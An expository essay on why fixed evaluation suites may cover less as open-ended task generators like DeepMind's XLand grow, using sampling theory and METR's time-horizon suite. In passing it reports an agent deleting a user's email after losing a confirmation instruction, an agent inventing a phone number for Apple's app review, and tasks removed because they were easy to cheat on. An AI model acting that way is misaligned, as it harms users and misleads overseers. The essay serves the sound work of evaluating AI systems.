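# Why fixed evaluation suites cover less as task generators grow more open-ended

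## Open-ended training, fixed tests and the argument about coverage

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives observations from an environment, picks actions, and gets a numerical reward that depends on the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. A task is an environment plus a rule for assigning reward. Many of the best-known agents of the 2010s learned a single game, and their developers tested them on that same game.

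Some research groups have since stopped writing tasks one at a time and instead write a procedural task generator, a program that assembles tasks from parts using rules and random choices. It can therefore produce far more tasks than anyone could list. The task space is the set of all tasks it could produce. Training is open-ended when tasks that are both novel and learnable keep appearing and nobody has planned a last one.

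Tests have changed less than training has. Developers typically choose a set of held-out tasks, which they keep out of training so that the agent cannot succeed from memory. They then leave the set unchanged, as a fixed suite, so that scores from different months remain comparable. One view is that a fixed suite covers a smaller and smaller share of what an agent can do as open-ended training goes on. Another is that a modest sample of tasks is enough, however many the generator could produce.

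### What an XLand task consists of

XLand, an environment from the AI company DeepMind, is a convenient example because *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines its tasks exactly. XLand is a simulated 3D space with realistic physics, in which up to three players walk around, carry objects and get in each other's way. Every task has three parts.

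- **The world** is the starting state: a layout of floors and ramps, the positions of the objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow), the positions of the players, and a gadget for each player. One type of gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three.
- **The game** is one goal for each player. A goal is a logical formula built from simple relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something, and their negations. "Hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent" is a goal with two options. Each player sees only its own goal.
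- **The co-players** are the other agents in the world. Each has a policy, meaning a rule that turns what it has observed into actions, and that policy is part of the task.

A task for *n* players is x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)), where w is the world, the g's are the goals and the π's are the policies of everyone except player 1, the agent under test. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, about two minutes of play. The agent earns 1 for each timestep when its goal holds and 0 otherwise. Two-player hide and seek needs only two short goals, g₁ = see(me, opponent) and g₂ = not(see(opponent, me)).

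Worlds, games and co-players interact. Suppose the agent's goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow one, and a co-player has the same goal. In an open world with both spheres in view, the best policy is to walk to the nearer one. If walls block the view along the way, the agent has to remember a route. If the only visible sphere is on a high floor, the agent may have to use another object to get up there. If the co-player tags on sight, the agent does best to stay hidden or tag first, even if the world is unchanged. Stooke and colleagues conclude that combining worlds, games and co-players yields more distinct challenges than the sum of their separate counts.

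During training, the XLand generator picks tasks based on how the agents are doing. For testing, the team used a fixed set of 1,678 world-game pairs and combined each with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag.

### Open-endedness and autocurricula

People have used "open-ended" loosely for decades. The definition that recent work on safety has picked up comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, tasks, versions of an agent) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

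- **Novelty.** For any t, and any later T, there is a still later T′ with a higher expected error: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- **Learnability.** For any artifact T, having seen more of the history lowers the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find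 none of them new.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span. AdA, a later DeepMind agent, trained in a successor environment with 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues judge it open-ended for only about a month of training, after which novelty levels off. They attribute the plateau to limits in both the task space and the size of the agent's neural network. They inferred the month from published results and did not compute the error terms in their own definition of open-endedness.

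Hughes and colleagues change what the observer models from one system to another. For AdA, the artifacts are successive versions of the agent, and the observer tries to predict its capabilities. For POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that run them, the observer models the features of the courses "or equivalently the skills the paired agents possess". The dispute over fixed suites is mostly about whether course features and agent skills really are equivalent, so that a new kind of task means a new kind of skill.

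An autocurriculum is a sequence of training tasks that arises from the agent's own progress or from other learning agents rather than from a designer's schedule. For instance, when one player in a competitive game finds a better strategy, its opponent faces a new problem that no designer wrote.

The term "autocurriculum" comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), who warned in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that an autocurriculum can go round in circles. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each player keeps having to respond to the other, but the same few challenges keep coming back. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. They expected that judging such agents by watching them would become intractable as autocurricula grew more open-ended,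 so they proposed a fixed suite of targeted tests.

### The two arguments

In the argument against fixed suites, a competency is the ability to succeed across a class of tasks rather than on just one of them.

1. The task space grows combinatorially. Tasks consist of parts, so an extra relation, tile or co-player multiplies the number of possible tasks.
2. The generator moves with the agent. What it produces late in training differs from what it produced early on, because the progress of the agent or its co-players shapes the tasks.
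3. New tasks bring new competencies.
4. A fixed suite samples only some of these competencies, namely those that its authors thought of or that their sampling procedure happened to reach.

Therefore untested competencies multiply as training continues, and the suite covers a shrinking share of what the agent can do.

The opposing argument has the same form:

1. Skills are few. Success across a huge task space depends on a small number of abilities, such as navigation, memory and anticipating an opponent.
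2. Skills cluster. Tasks that draw on the same ability tend to be passed or failed together, so the result on one predicts the results on the others.
3. Skills transfer. What an agent learned on its training tasks carries over to tasks outside training, including tasks that the generator has not produced yet.
4. A fixed suite can include several tasks for each skill.

Therefore a sparse sample of tasks is enough, and the size of the task space hardly matters.

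Someone who holds the second view can accept the first two premises of the coverage argument; the disagreement is over premise 3. A count of tasks does not establish that premise, even one as large as XLand's (more than 10³⁷ two-player games), because much of the number comes from variations that should make no difference to skill. Stooke and colleagues themselves treat holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple sphere as equally hard. AdA provides similar evidence, since its 25 billion task variants supplied only roughly a month of novelty, although the network's limited size may be part of the reason. In the two-sphere example, however, swapping one co-player for another turned a walk across a room into a problem of evasion. The strength of the coverage argument therefore depends on the proportion of combinations that create a new demand rather than a superficial change.

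Premise 2 is not enough either. A generator can adapt to the agent and still repeat old challenges, which a suite that once covered them would still cover. Even if new competencies keep arriving, they have to arrive fairly quickly for the untested ones to "multiply". If they arrived slowly, the suite would be only somewhat out of date, which is a much milder complaint.

The opposing argument also has a weakness in how it uses transfer. An agent that transfers widely can do more things that nobody has tested. A sparse sample is enough only if its scores predict performance on those other tasks, and the argument relies on the clustering premise for that. Evidence of transfer without evidence of clustering would, if anything, support the claim that fixed suites cover less.

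### Who argues what, and on what evidence

The authors who come closest to the coverage argument write mainly about safety, and each defends a part of it.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss a tension between creativity and control that bears on premise 2. The designer of an open-ended search sets up incentives and an environment, but the products may lie so far from those starting conditions that predicting them looks intractable. They leave open the possibility that such searches have higher-level regularities and end up in similar places. To find out, they propose running a search for a while, forking it into copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If the copies ended up with much the same abilities, a fixed suite written after one run would probably serve for the next. The paper reports no such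 experiment, and they say they have few confident recommendations.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) take a stronger line in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, that one-time testing cannot establish that such a system is safe, and that benchmarks should evolve alongside it. Formally, let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and let ε be the most harm anyone would accept. Certification fails if an artifact soon after t has R_t ≤ ε while a later one has R_t > ε. This describes a possible failure precisely but does not show that it is likely, because novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, not necessarily more harmful. Sheth and colleagues concede as much for the parallel claim about alignment with human values, which they say novelty and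 learnability alone do not imply.

They run no experiments and rely on reported incidents with agents that they regard as precursors of open-ended systems. In one incident, an agent running on the OpenClaw software lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation during a long session and began deleting a user's email. This failure has little to do with new competencies, and a fixed test with long sessions could plausibly have caught it.

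Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, criticize static tests in general. They call for an "antifragile" approach, in which a system improves through exposure to shocks, and they list "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a red flag. Their formal argument compares the real environment M with the developers' distorted picture of it, M†. The robustness gap is the difference in real value between the best policy for M and the chosen policy, which is the one that looks best in M†. Suppose the chosen policy's value in M† is too high by at least c, the truly best policy's value in M† is off by at most e, and the chosen policy's value in M† exceeds the truly best policy's by at most d. Then the gap is at least c − (d + e), which is positive whenever c exceeds d + e.

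The algebra is fine, but it doesn't show that the catastrophes are "inevitable", as the paper's text calls them. The theorem behind that word, which Jin and Lee adapt from earlier work, shows that in any environment with at least three states and two steps one *can construct* a distorted picture with disastrous results. How often real developers hold such a picture is an empirical question, and the paper offers examples, such as the steady discovery of new ways around the safeguards of language models, but no measurements. The proof also doesn't depend on a generator that keeps producing tasks, so it supports the claim that a fixed test can miss something important, but not the further claim that the share it misses grows over time.

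Of these authors, only Stooke and colleagues had to build and use a test suite for a task space of this kind, and they are hard to place in either camp. They call even measuring an agent's learning progress "an open research problem". Rewards on different tasks are not comparable, and an average over a large set hides failures on any small group of tasks. Looking only at the worst case doesn't help either, since a single impossible task would give every agent a score of zero. They also thought that arbitrary sampling of a few thousand tasks could badly underrepresent the space, so they skewed the sampling to spread the test tasks evenly over features such as how competitive a game is. All of this fits the coverage argument.

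The main result of "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" gives some support to opponents of the argument that fixed tests cover less as task generators grow more open-ended. The final agent scored some reward on every held-out test task that a human could solve, including kinds of game it had never met in training. This measures transfer, but the bar is low, because an agent scores some reward if its goal holds at just one of 900 timesteps. The result also doesn't show how well the 11,746 test tasks represent the rest of XLand, because nobody scored the agent on the rest.

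## What it means for a test suite to cover a task space

Whether a fixed suite covers less over time depends on how coverage is measured. "Coverage" can mean at least five things, and a suite can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of test tasks divided by the number of tasks in the space. By this measure, every suite for a large space covers almost nothing. XLand's test set contains at most 1,678 of more than 10³⁷ two-player games, fewer than one in 10³³, and even a suite a million times larger would contain a negligible share. But a suite can be informative even when its share is tiny. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, yet a programmer who has tried a few hundred well-chosen sums can have some confidence in it because the same few steps handle every input.

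Coverage measured as a share of probability is the chance that the next task belongs to a type already in the suite, so frequent tasks count for more than rare ones. The probability distribution over tasks could be the generator's own, the mix of tasks that users will bring, or something more abstract. For example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, weighted by complexity. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) object in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that nobody can compute this average and that it perhaps gives too much weight to the simplest tasks.

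The choice of weights can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which sets the weights by solving a game played on the table of scores, so that adding duplicate tasks makes no difference. When they reanalysed scores on Atari video games this way, human players tied with the best agents, which suggested to them that nobody had yet built an agent that was better than humans across the whole collection.

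The share of competencies is the number of competencies that at least one test task exercises, divided by the total number that the task space calls on. The argument against fixed suites uses this measure. It can be far higher than the share of tasks because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, two hundred tasks that look different may all test the same skill. Calculating it requires deciding when two tasks call on different competencies, which is itself a hard problem.

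Worst-case coverage is stricter. It requires that no untested task could go much worse than the tested ones did. A safety guarantee requires this kind of coverage, but no random sample can provide it, because a single disastrous task among 10³⁷ will almost certainly not be in the sample.

The last measure, range of difficulty, has caused the most visible trouble for testers in 2026.

### Range of difficulty: METR's task suite

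A suite's range of difficulty is the span from its easiest task to its hardest. If an agent passes every task, the suite gives only a lower bound on the agent's ability, however well chosen the tasks are in other respects.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has run into this limit. It has models attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long a human expert takes. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task duration at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that locating this point requires both easy tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't.

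In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The suite soon had too few long tasks to measure new models precisely. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Since May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

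Running out of hard tasks also made the results more fragile. METR (2026) reported in March that the estimates had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a November update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original suite. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so the suite again includes tasks that models fail. METR does not claim to have solved the problem, and a 2026 post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and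 are getting harder to measure*.

These repairs extended the suite's range but made its results somewhat less comparable with earlier ones. The January additions changed the scores of models that had not changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons from 2023 on fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals, and random noise explains part of the movement. But METR thinks it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

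Human time also measures difficulty for AI models unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for the models. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. A suite with many tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range would look well spread on METR's scale while repeatedly testing nearly the same level of difficulty.

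A wide range of difficulty doesn't guarantee a wide range of competencies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a benchmark whose tasks ranged in length from one second to 16 hours, but all of them involved software or research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, the kind of demand that XLand's co-players create.

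METR's case supports only part of the argument against fixed suites. People wrote its tasks without an open-ended generator, and the suite fell behind because models got better at the kind of task it already contained. Understanding the effect of a growing task space requires some sampling theory.

### Why the size of the space does not spoil an average

Suppose testers draw *n* tasks independently and at random from a stated distribution, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Let μ be the agent's true mean score over the whole distribution, and m its mean score on the sample. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the two can differ by ε or more:

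P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 tasks, ε is about 0.014. If the agent averages 0.80 on the sample, its true mean is very probably between 0.786 and 0.814.

The formula has no term for the number of tasks in the space, so the margin is 0.014 whether the space contains a million tasks or 10³⁷. For the same reason, a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. Cutting the margin to a tenth, however, takes a hundred times as many test tasks. The margin is about 0.14 with 100 tasks, and reducing it to 0.014 takes 10,000.

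So the number of possible tasks doesn't prevent a fixed suite from measuring an agent's average performance, as long as the task distribution doesn't change. XLand has 10³⁷ games, but a sample of 10,000 tasks can still be useful for estimating that average. But the estimate can be accurate even when most of the tasks it summarizes remain unexamined.

### What a growing number of competencies does spoil

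Now suppose the tasks call on K different competencies, all equally common, and each task exercises exactly one. A random test misses a particular competency with probability 1 − 1/K. All *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/K) when K is large. On average, then, the suite meets a share of about

1 − e^(−n/K)

of the competencies. For a suite of 10,000 random tasks:

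| Competencies (K) | Share met by at least one test | Competencies never tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | probably none |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 90,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 990,000 |

The margin of error on the average is 0.014 in every row. Suppose an agent has mastered all but 500 of 100,000 competencies and always fails on those 500. Its true mean score is 0.995. In 10,000 random tests it fails about 50 times, so the suite estimates the average accurately, but those failures reveal only about 48 of the 500 competencies it lacks.

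Coverage falls slowly over the first few doublings of K, then more steeply. A suite of 10,000 tests covers over 99% of 2,000 competencies, 92% of 4,000, 71% of 8,000, and 46% of 16,000. From there, each doubling of K cuts coverage roughly in half. A suite's early coverage could therefore be a poor guide to its later coverage, because it can stay nearly complete through several doublings and then deteriorate quickly.

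The dispute is therefore about how K, the number of competencies, grows as the generator produces more tasks. If every tenfold increase in tasks adds 100 competencies, a space of 10³⁷ tasks requires 3,700 of them, and 10,000 random tests still cover 93%. If competencies grow in proportion to tasks, the same tests cover almost none. Both cases have the same combinatorial explosion of tasks, so counting tasks can't distinguish them. The formula can't either, because K is one of its inputs.

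The model makes some simplifications, which don't all bias its coverage estimates in the same direction. For example, real tasks usually exercise several competencies at once. If each task exercises ten, chosen at random, then 10,000 tests exercise competencies 100,000 times, and the share met in the row for K = 100,000 rises from 9.5% to 63%. However, a failure on such a task doesn't show which of the ten competencies was missing.

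Real competencies, however, are not equally common. Unequal frequencies always lower the expected share of competencies that a random sample covers, because more of the tests fall on the common ones. A single test also gives little evidence about a competency. With K = 10,000, the suite has one test per competency on average, but only about 8% of the competencies get three or more. If testers want several results for each competency, the table overstates coverage.

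### When an agent passes every test

An agent can earn a perfect score and still have rare failures. If it fails on a fraction p of the task distribution, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", under which an agent with no failures in *n* tests has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

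For 10,000 tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. That is excellent coverage if measured by share of probability. It is weaker if measured by share of competencies, because the agent could completely lack 30 out of 100,000 equally common competencies and stay within the bound. The bound gives no assurance about the worst case. If the testers drew uniformly from 10³⁷ games, a failure rate of 0.03% would still allow 3 × 10³³ games that the agent loses every time.

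High reliability is hard to demonstrate for the same reason. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time on one kind of task, testers need about 300 straight passes on tasks of that kind. METR's whole suite had only 228 tasks, and they varied widely in length. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon. It would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

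Running the same tasks again does not solve this problem, because the *n* in these formulas has to be the number of separate tasks, not attempts. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. For those two thirds, the five extra runs added almost no information.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, write that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. They want to measure what an agent can accomplish at best, when testers give it enough resources and help it past incidental obstacles. In their experiment, a single agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable manual intervention and at a cost of about $1,000. Their claim holds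 for that purpose, since one success shows that a task is possible, but not for showing that an agent rarely fails. By the rule of three, that takes a larger sample the lower the claimed failure rate. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that a one-off success may tell us little about a typical attempt. A best-case test can reveal an ability that no benchmark covers, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

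### Estimating what the sample has missed

Nobody knows K for a real task space, but testers can still estimate how much a random sample has missed, as long as they can sort the sampled tasks into types. They estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next sampled task belongs to a type not yet seen in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given proportion of genetic variation.

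The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by *n*. To see why it works, take one task out of the sample and pretend that it is the next one to arrive. It would be a surprise only if its type occurs nowhere else in the sample. Do this for each task in turn, and the fraction of surprises is the number of types seen once, divided by *n*. Since each comparison uses a sample that is one task short, the estimate comes out slightly too high on average, but with thousands of tests this hardly matters. (*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, from 2014, likewise describes the estimate as slightly biased.)

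The table gives a way to check the estimate. With 100,000 equally common competencies and 10,000 tests, about 9,050 competencies should appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is then 90.5%, which agrees with the 9.5% coverage in the table. Testers can calculate this estimate without knowing K.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error lies between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With n = 10,000 tests, the typical error is at most about 0.008, whatever the distribution. That is very good if the missing mass is 30%, but it is thousands of times larger than a missing mass of one in a million.

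*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass for every possible distribution. Good-Turing achieves this for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare types together make up a good part of the probability. It fails for geometric distributions, in which each type is rarer than the one before by a constant factor and only a few types are ever on the border between seen and unseen. Testers can therefore learn that a suite is missing a lot, but when it seems to be missing very little, they may be unable to tell whether the remainder is one task in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, a difference that matters when a failure would be catastrophic.

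A heavy tail also makes the missing mass shrink slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of distinct types found in n tests is D(n) = 10√n, so 10,000 tests turn up 1,000 types. The missing mass is the rate at which new types appear, which is the slope of this curve, 5/√n. After 10,000 tests it is 5%. Halving it to 2.5% takes 40,000 tests, four times as many, and reaching 0.1% takes 25 million. With 10,000 equally common types, by contrast, going from 10,000 tests to 40,000 cuts the missing mass from 37% to under 2%.

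In the heavy-tailed example, the number of types is unlimited. After 10,000 tests, the suite covers 95% of the probability but, strictly speaking, 0% of the types, because it includes only 1,000 of infinitely many. Whether it covers nearly everything or almost nothing therefore depends on whether we measure coverage by probability or by the share of types.

The estimate also improves slowly in such a case. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that if the number of types grows roughly as n^α, the relative error of Good-Turing shrinks roughly as n^(−α/2), and that this rate is nearly the best possible. For square-root growth (α = 1/2), halving the relative error takes about sixteen times as many tests.

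All of this depends on how testers sort tasks into types. In a physical simulation like XLand, no two starting positions may be exactly alike. If testers treat every variation as a new type, each type occurs once and the estimated missing mass stays at 100% however many tasks they sample. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good-Turing so that a new item counts as seen if it lies within a chosen distance of a sampled one. Testers have to choose this distance themselves, because the statistics don't determine it. If it is too small, moving a cube by a centimetre makes a new type, and if it is too large, walking across a room and searching the same room count as one type.

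### What the formulas assume

Hoeffding's inequality, the rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate all assume random sampling, but neither suite discussed here was sampled randomly. Stooke and colleagues spread XLand's test tasks over features of the games, and METR selects its tasks by hand. Selecting tasks can be more efficient than sampling them. With a complete list of K competencies, designers could test all of them with K tasks, one for each, while random sampling would need about 3K tasks to test 95% of them. But designers can write tasks only for the competencies they know about, and the formulas then can't bound what the untested part of the task space might contain.

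A missing mass of 1% also applies only to the task distribution that the sample came from, whether the tasks came from a generator or from users. If the generator changes its tasks in response to the agent, next month's tasks come from a different distribution, and the old estimate doesn't apply to them.

Finally, a task's score has to reflect the competency the task exercises. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a capable agent can fail because it ran into a rate limit or a test meant to keep out bots. An agent can also earn a good score through a loophole. In its January revision, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on. Even a correct score may leave out relevant behavior. The agent that got its app into the App Store would have passed a test that checked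 only whether Apple accepted the app, but the experimenters found in its logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process.

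## How combinatorial task spaces outgrow a test suite

XLand builds more than 10³⁷ two-player games from a short list of parts, and builds more than 10¹⁶ layouts for the game worlds in the same way. A few thousand test tasks could still be enough if most of these games were duplicates or near-duplicates, or if agents' failures depended on only a few parts at a time.

### How products make the numbers

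XLand's goals use 212 atomic predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "I am holding the purple cube". With nine objects and two players, 18 predicates are about holding something, 54 are about two things being near each other, 74 are about one thing seeing another, and 66 are about an object or player being on a floor of one of six colours.

An option is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. With 212 predicates to choose from, there are 212 × 211 × 210 / 6, or about 1.6 million, possible three-predicate options. Each further step multiplies the number of possibilities.

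| What the designer combines | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Three predicates into an option | 1.6 million |
| Three options into a goal | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two goals into a two-player game | 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| Three goals into a three-player game | 6 × 10⁵⁵ |

Adding one player multiplies the number of games by 4 × 10¹⁸, though the designer has added only one more goal.

The table uses the upper of two bounds that Stooke and colleagues prove. This bound counts some games more than once because it treats the same options in a different order as a new goal. Their lower bound is about 2 × 10³⁴ for 200 predicates, but that formula counts a predicate and its negation separately, and their list of 212 leaves out negations. Doubling the list to 424 raises the lower bound to about 3 × 10⁴⁰. So 10³⁷ is uncertain by a few powers of ten in either direction, which doesn't affect a comparison with a few thousand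 tests.

The count of worlds takes more care, because most random arrangements of tiles are unplayable. A 9 by 9 grid has 81 positions, and allowing any tile anywhere gives an upper bound of about 10¹⁴⁰. For a lower bound, Stooke and colleagues look only at every other tile in each direction, which leaves a 5 by 5 grid. Each of its 25 tiles can have one of six heights, so there are 6²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, arrangements. They drew 200,000 of these at random and found that in about 0.07% a player could get from any tile to any other. That leaves about 2 × 10¹⁶ layouts. (They say that their figure of more than 10¹⁶ already allows for the eight rotations and reflections of a square, but dividing 2 × 10¹⁶ by eight gives only 2.5 × 10¹⁵.)

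Pairing 10¹⁶ layouts with 10³⁷ games gives 10⁵³ combinations, before anyone has placed an object or chosen a co-player.

### What the test set contains

Stooke and colleagues worried that an arbitrary sample of XLand's tasks would miss much of their variety and be too sparse to show how gradually tasks vary. Their experiments with random games support the first worry. They generated 1,000 random games for each number of options from one to three, and none was a fully competitive game, in which the players can never earn reward at the same moment. Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag are both fully competitive, so a random test set would probably contain no games like them.

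Stooke and colleagues therefore restricted the space and then balanced the sample. Test games have two or three players, at most three options per goal and at most three predicates per option. A game's goals use at most six different predicates in total, so that a person can understand the game quickly. The researchers sorted games by how competitive they are and by whether the players have equally hard goals, and took the same number from each group. Within each group, they took equal numbers of games with one, two or three options and with different numbers of predicates. Since random sampling almost never produced the extreme cases, they used a search procedure that edits a game step by step until it has the desired properties.

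They chose the worlds differently. They first trained an agent on one simple goal, reaching a particular object, while a program kept altering the worlds. The program kept a new world if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, the surviving worlds became harder to navigate. The team sampled evenly across the whole process to get test worlds that range from open rooms to mazes with long, forking paths. They also added some worlds with features they had rarely seen, such as central islands and narrow doorways.

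Finally, they paired worlds and games at random and ran every pair with each of the seven co-players. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the other five are agents trained on simpler tasks earlier in the project. Because each pair appears seven times, the 11,746 test tasks contain at most 1,678 different games.

Limiting each game to six predicates leaves at most about 5 × 10²³ two-player games, even counting negations. That is some 20 trillion times fewer than the 10³⁷ games that XLand's goal language can express. The procedure that Stooke and colleagues describe for generating games works within this limit and makes three of the six predicates by changing the colours in the other three, so it reaches only a small part of the 10³⁷. Even within the limit, the test set contains fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the possible games.

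### XLand 2.0 adds rules

The successor environment lets designers change what happens in the world as well as what earns reward. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes its production rules, each of which has a condition and a list of objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the player has to discover them by experiment.

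The team estimates that goals and rules can produce at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. This assumes four shapes, three colours, seven predicates, up to five rules that each create up to three objects, seven ways of hiding information, and up to 20 objects in the scene. Four shapes in three colours make 12 kinds of object. One rule combines a predicate, two objects for its condition and three objects to create, so there are 7 × 12⁵, or about 1.7 million, possible rules. A sequence of five rules can therefore take about 10³¹ forms, before counting the choice of goal.

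To build a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player has to trigger in order. It then adds distracting objects and "dead-end" rules, which can use up something the player needs and make the task impossible to finish.

XLand 2.0 has a larger task space than XLand but a smaller test set of 1,000 tasks. The team drew them from the same distribution as its pool of training tasks and did not balance them by feature. By the sampling formula for averages, 1,000 random tasks are enough to estimate a mean score to within about 0.04, but they can easily miss rare situations. The team also wrote 58 tasks by hand. In one, called "Push, don't lift", hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, so the player has to push objects, whereas nearly all the generated tasks involve lifting.

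### Many tasks may be the same task

Stooke and colleagues already remove some duplicates, which partly answers the objection that these numbers count the same problem many times over. For instance, they treat "see a purple sphere or don't see one" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one" as the same goal, because both always give reward. To keep test games out of training, the generator also rejects as a duplicate any training game that matches a test game after a change of colours.

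Recolouring alone makes little difference to the total. There are six ways to permute three colours and XLand's goals refer to three shapes, so a game has at most 6³ = 216 recoloured versions, including itself. Dividing 10³⁷ by 216 still leaves about 5 × 10³⁴ games. For 1,678 games to cover all 10³⁷, each would have to represent about 6 × 10³³ games.

A recoloured game can also be a different task if the world stays the same. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere" are equally hard on average, but not in a world where the purple sphere is at the player's feet and the yellow one is on a high ledge.

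Grouping together goals that call for the same behaviour would reduce the number much further. A player with three options needs to satisfy only one of them. If it always does best by pursuing the easiest, then every goal with the same easiest option calls for the same behaviour, and the 4 × 10¹⁸ goals reduce to about 1.6 million options. That assumption seems reasonable for a player alone in a room with no obstacles.

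Testing options one at a time fails when a co-player can block an option. Stooke and colleagues include an XLand game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, in which each player can earn reward by holding a yellow, purple or black sphere, but each choice loses to one of the others. The best option depends on what the opponent is holding, so the player has to keep all three in mind and switch between them. Separate tests of the three options would have missed this main difficulty. Nobody has counted how many XLand games are like this.

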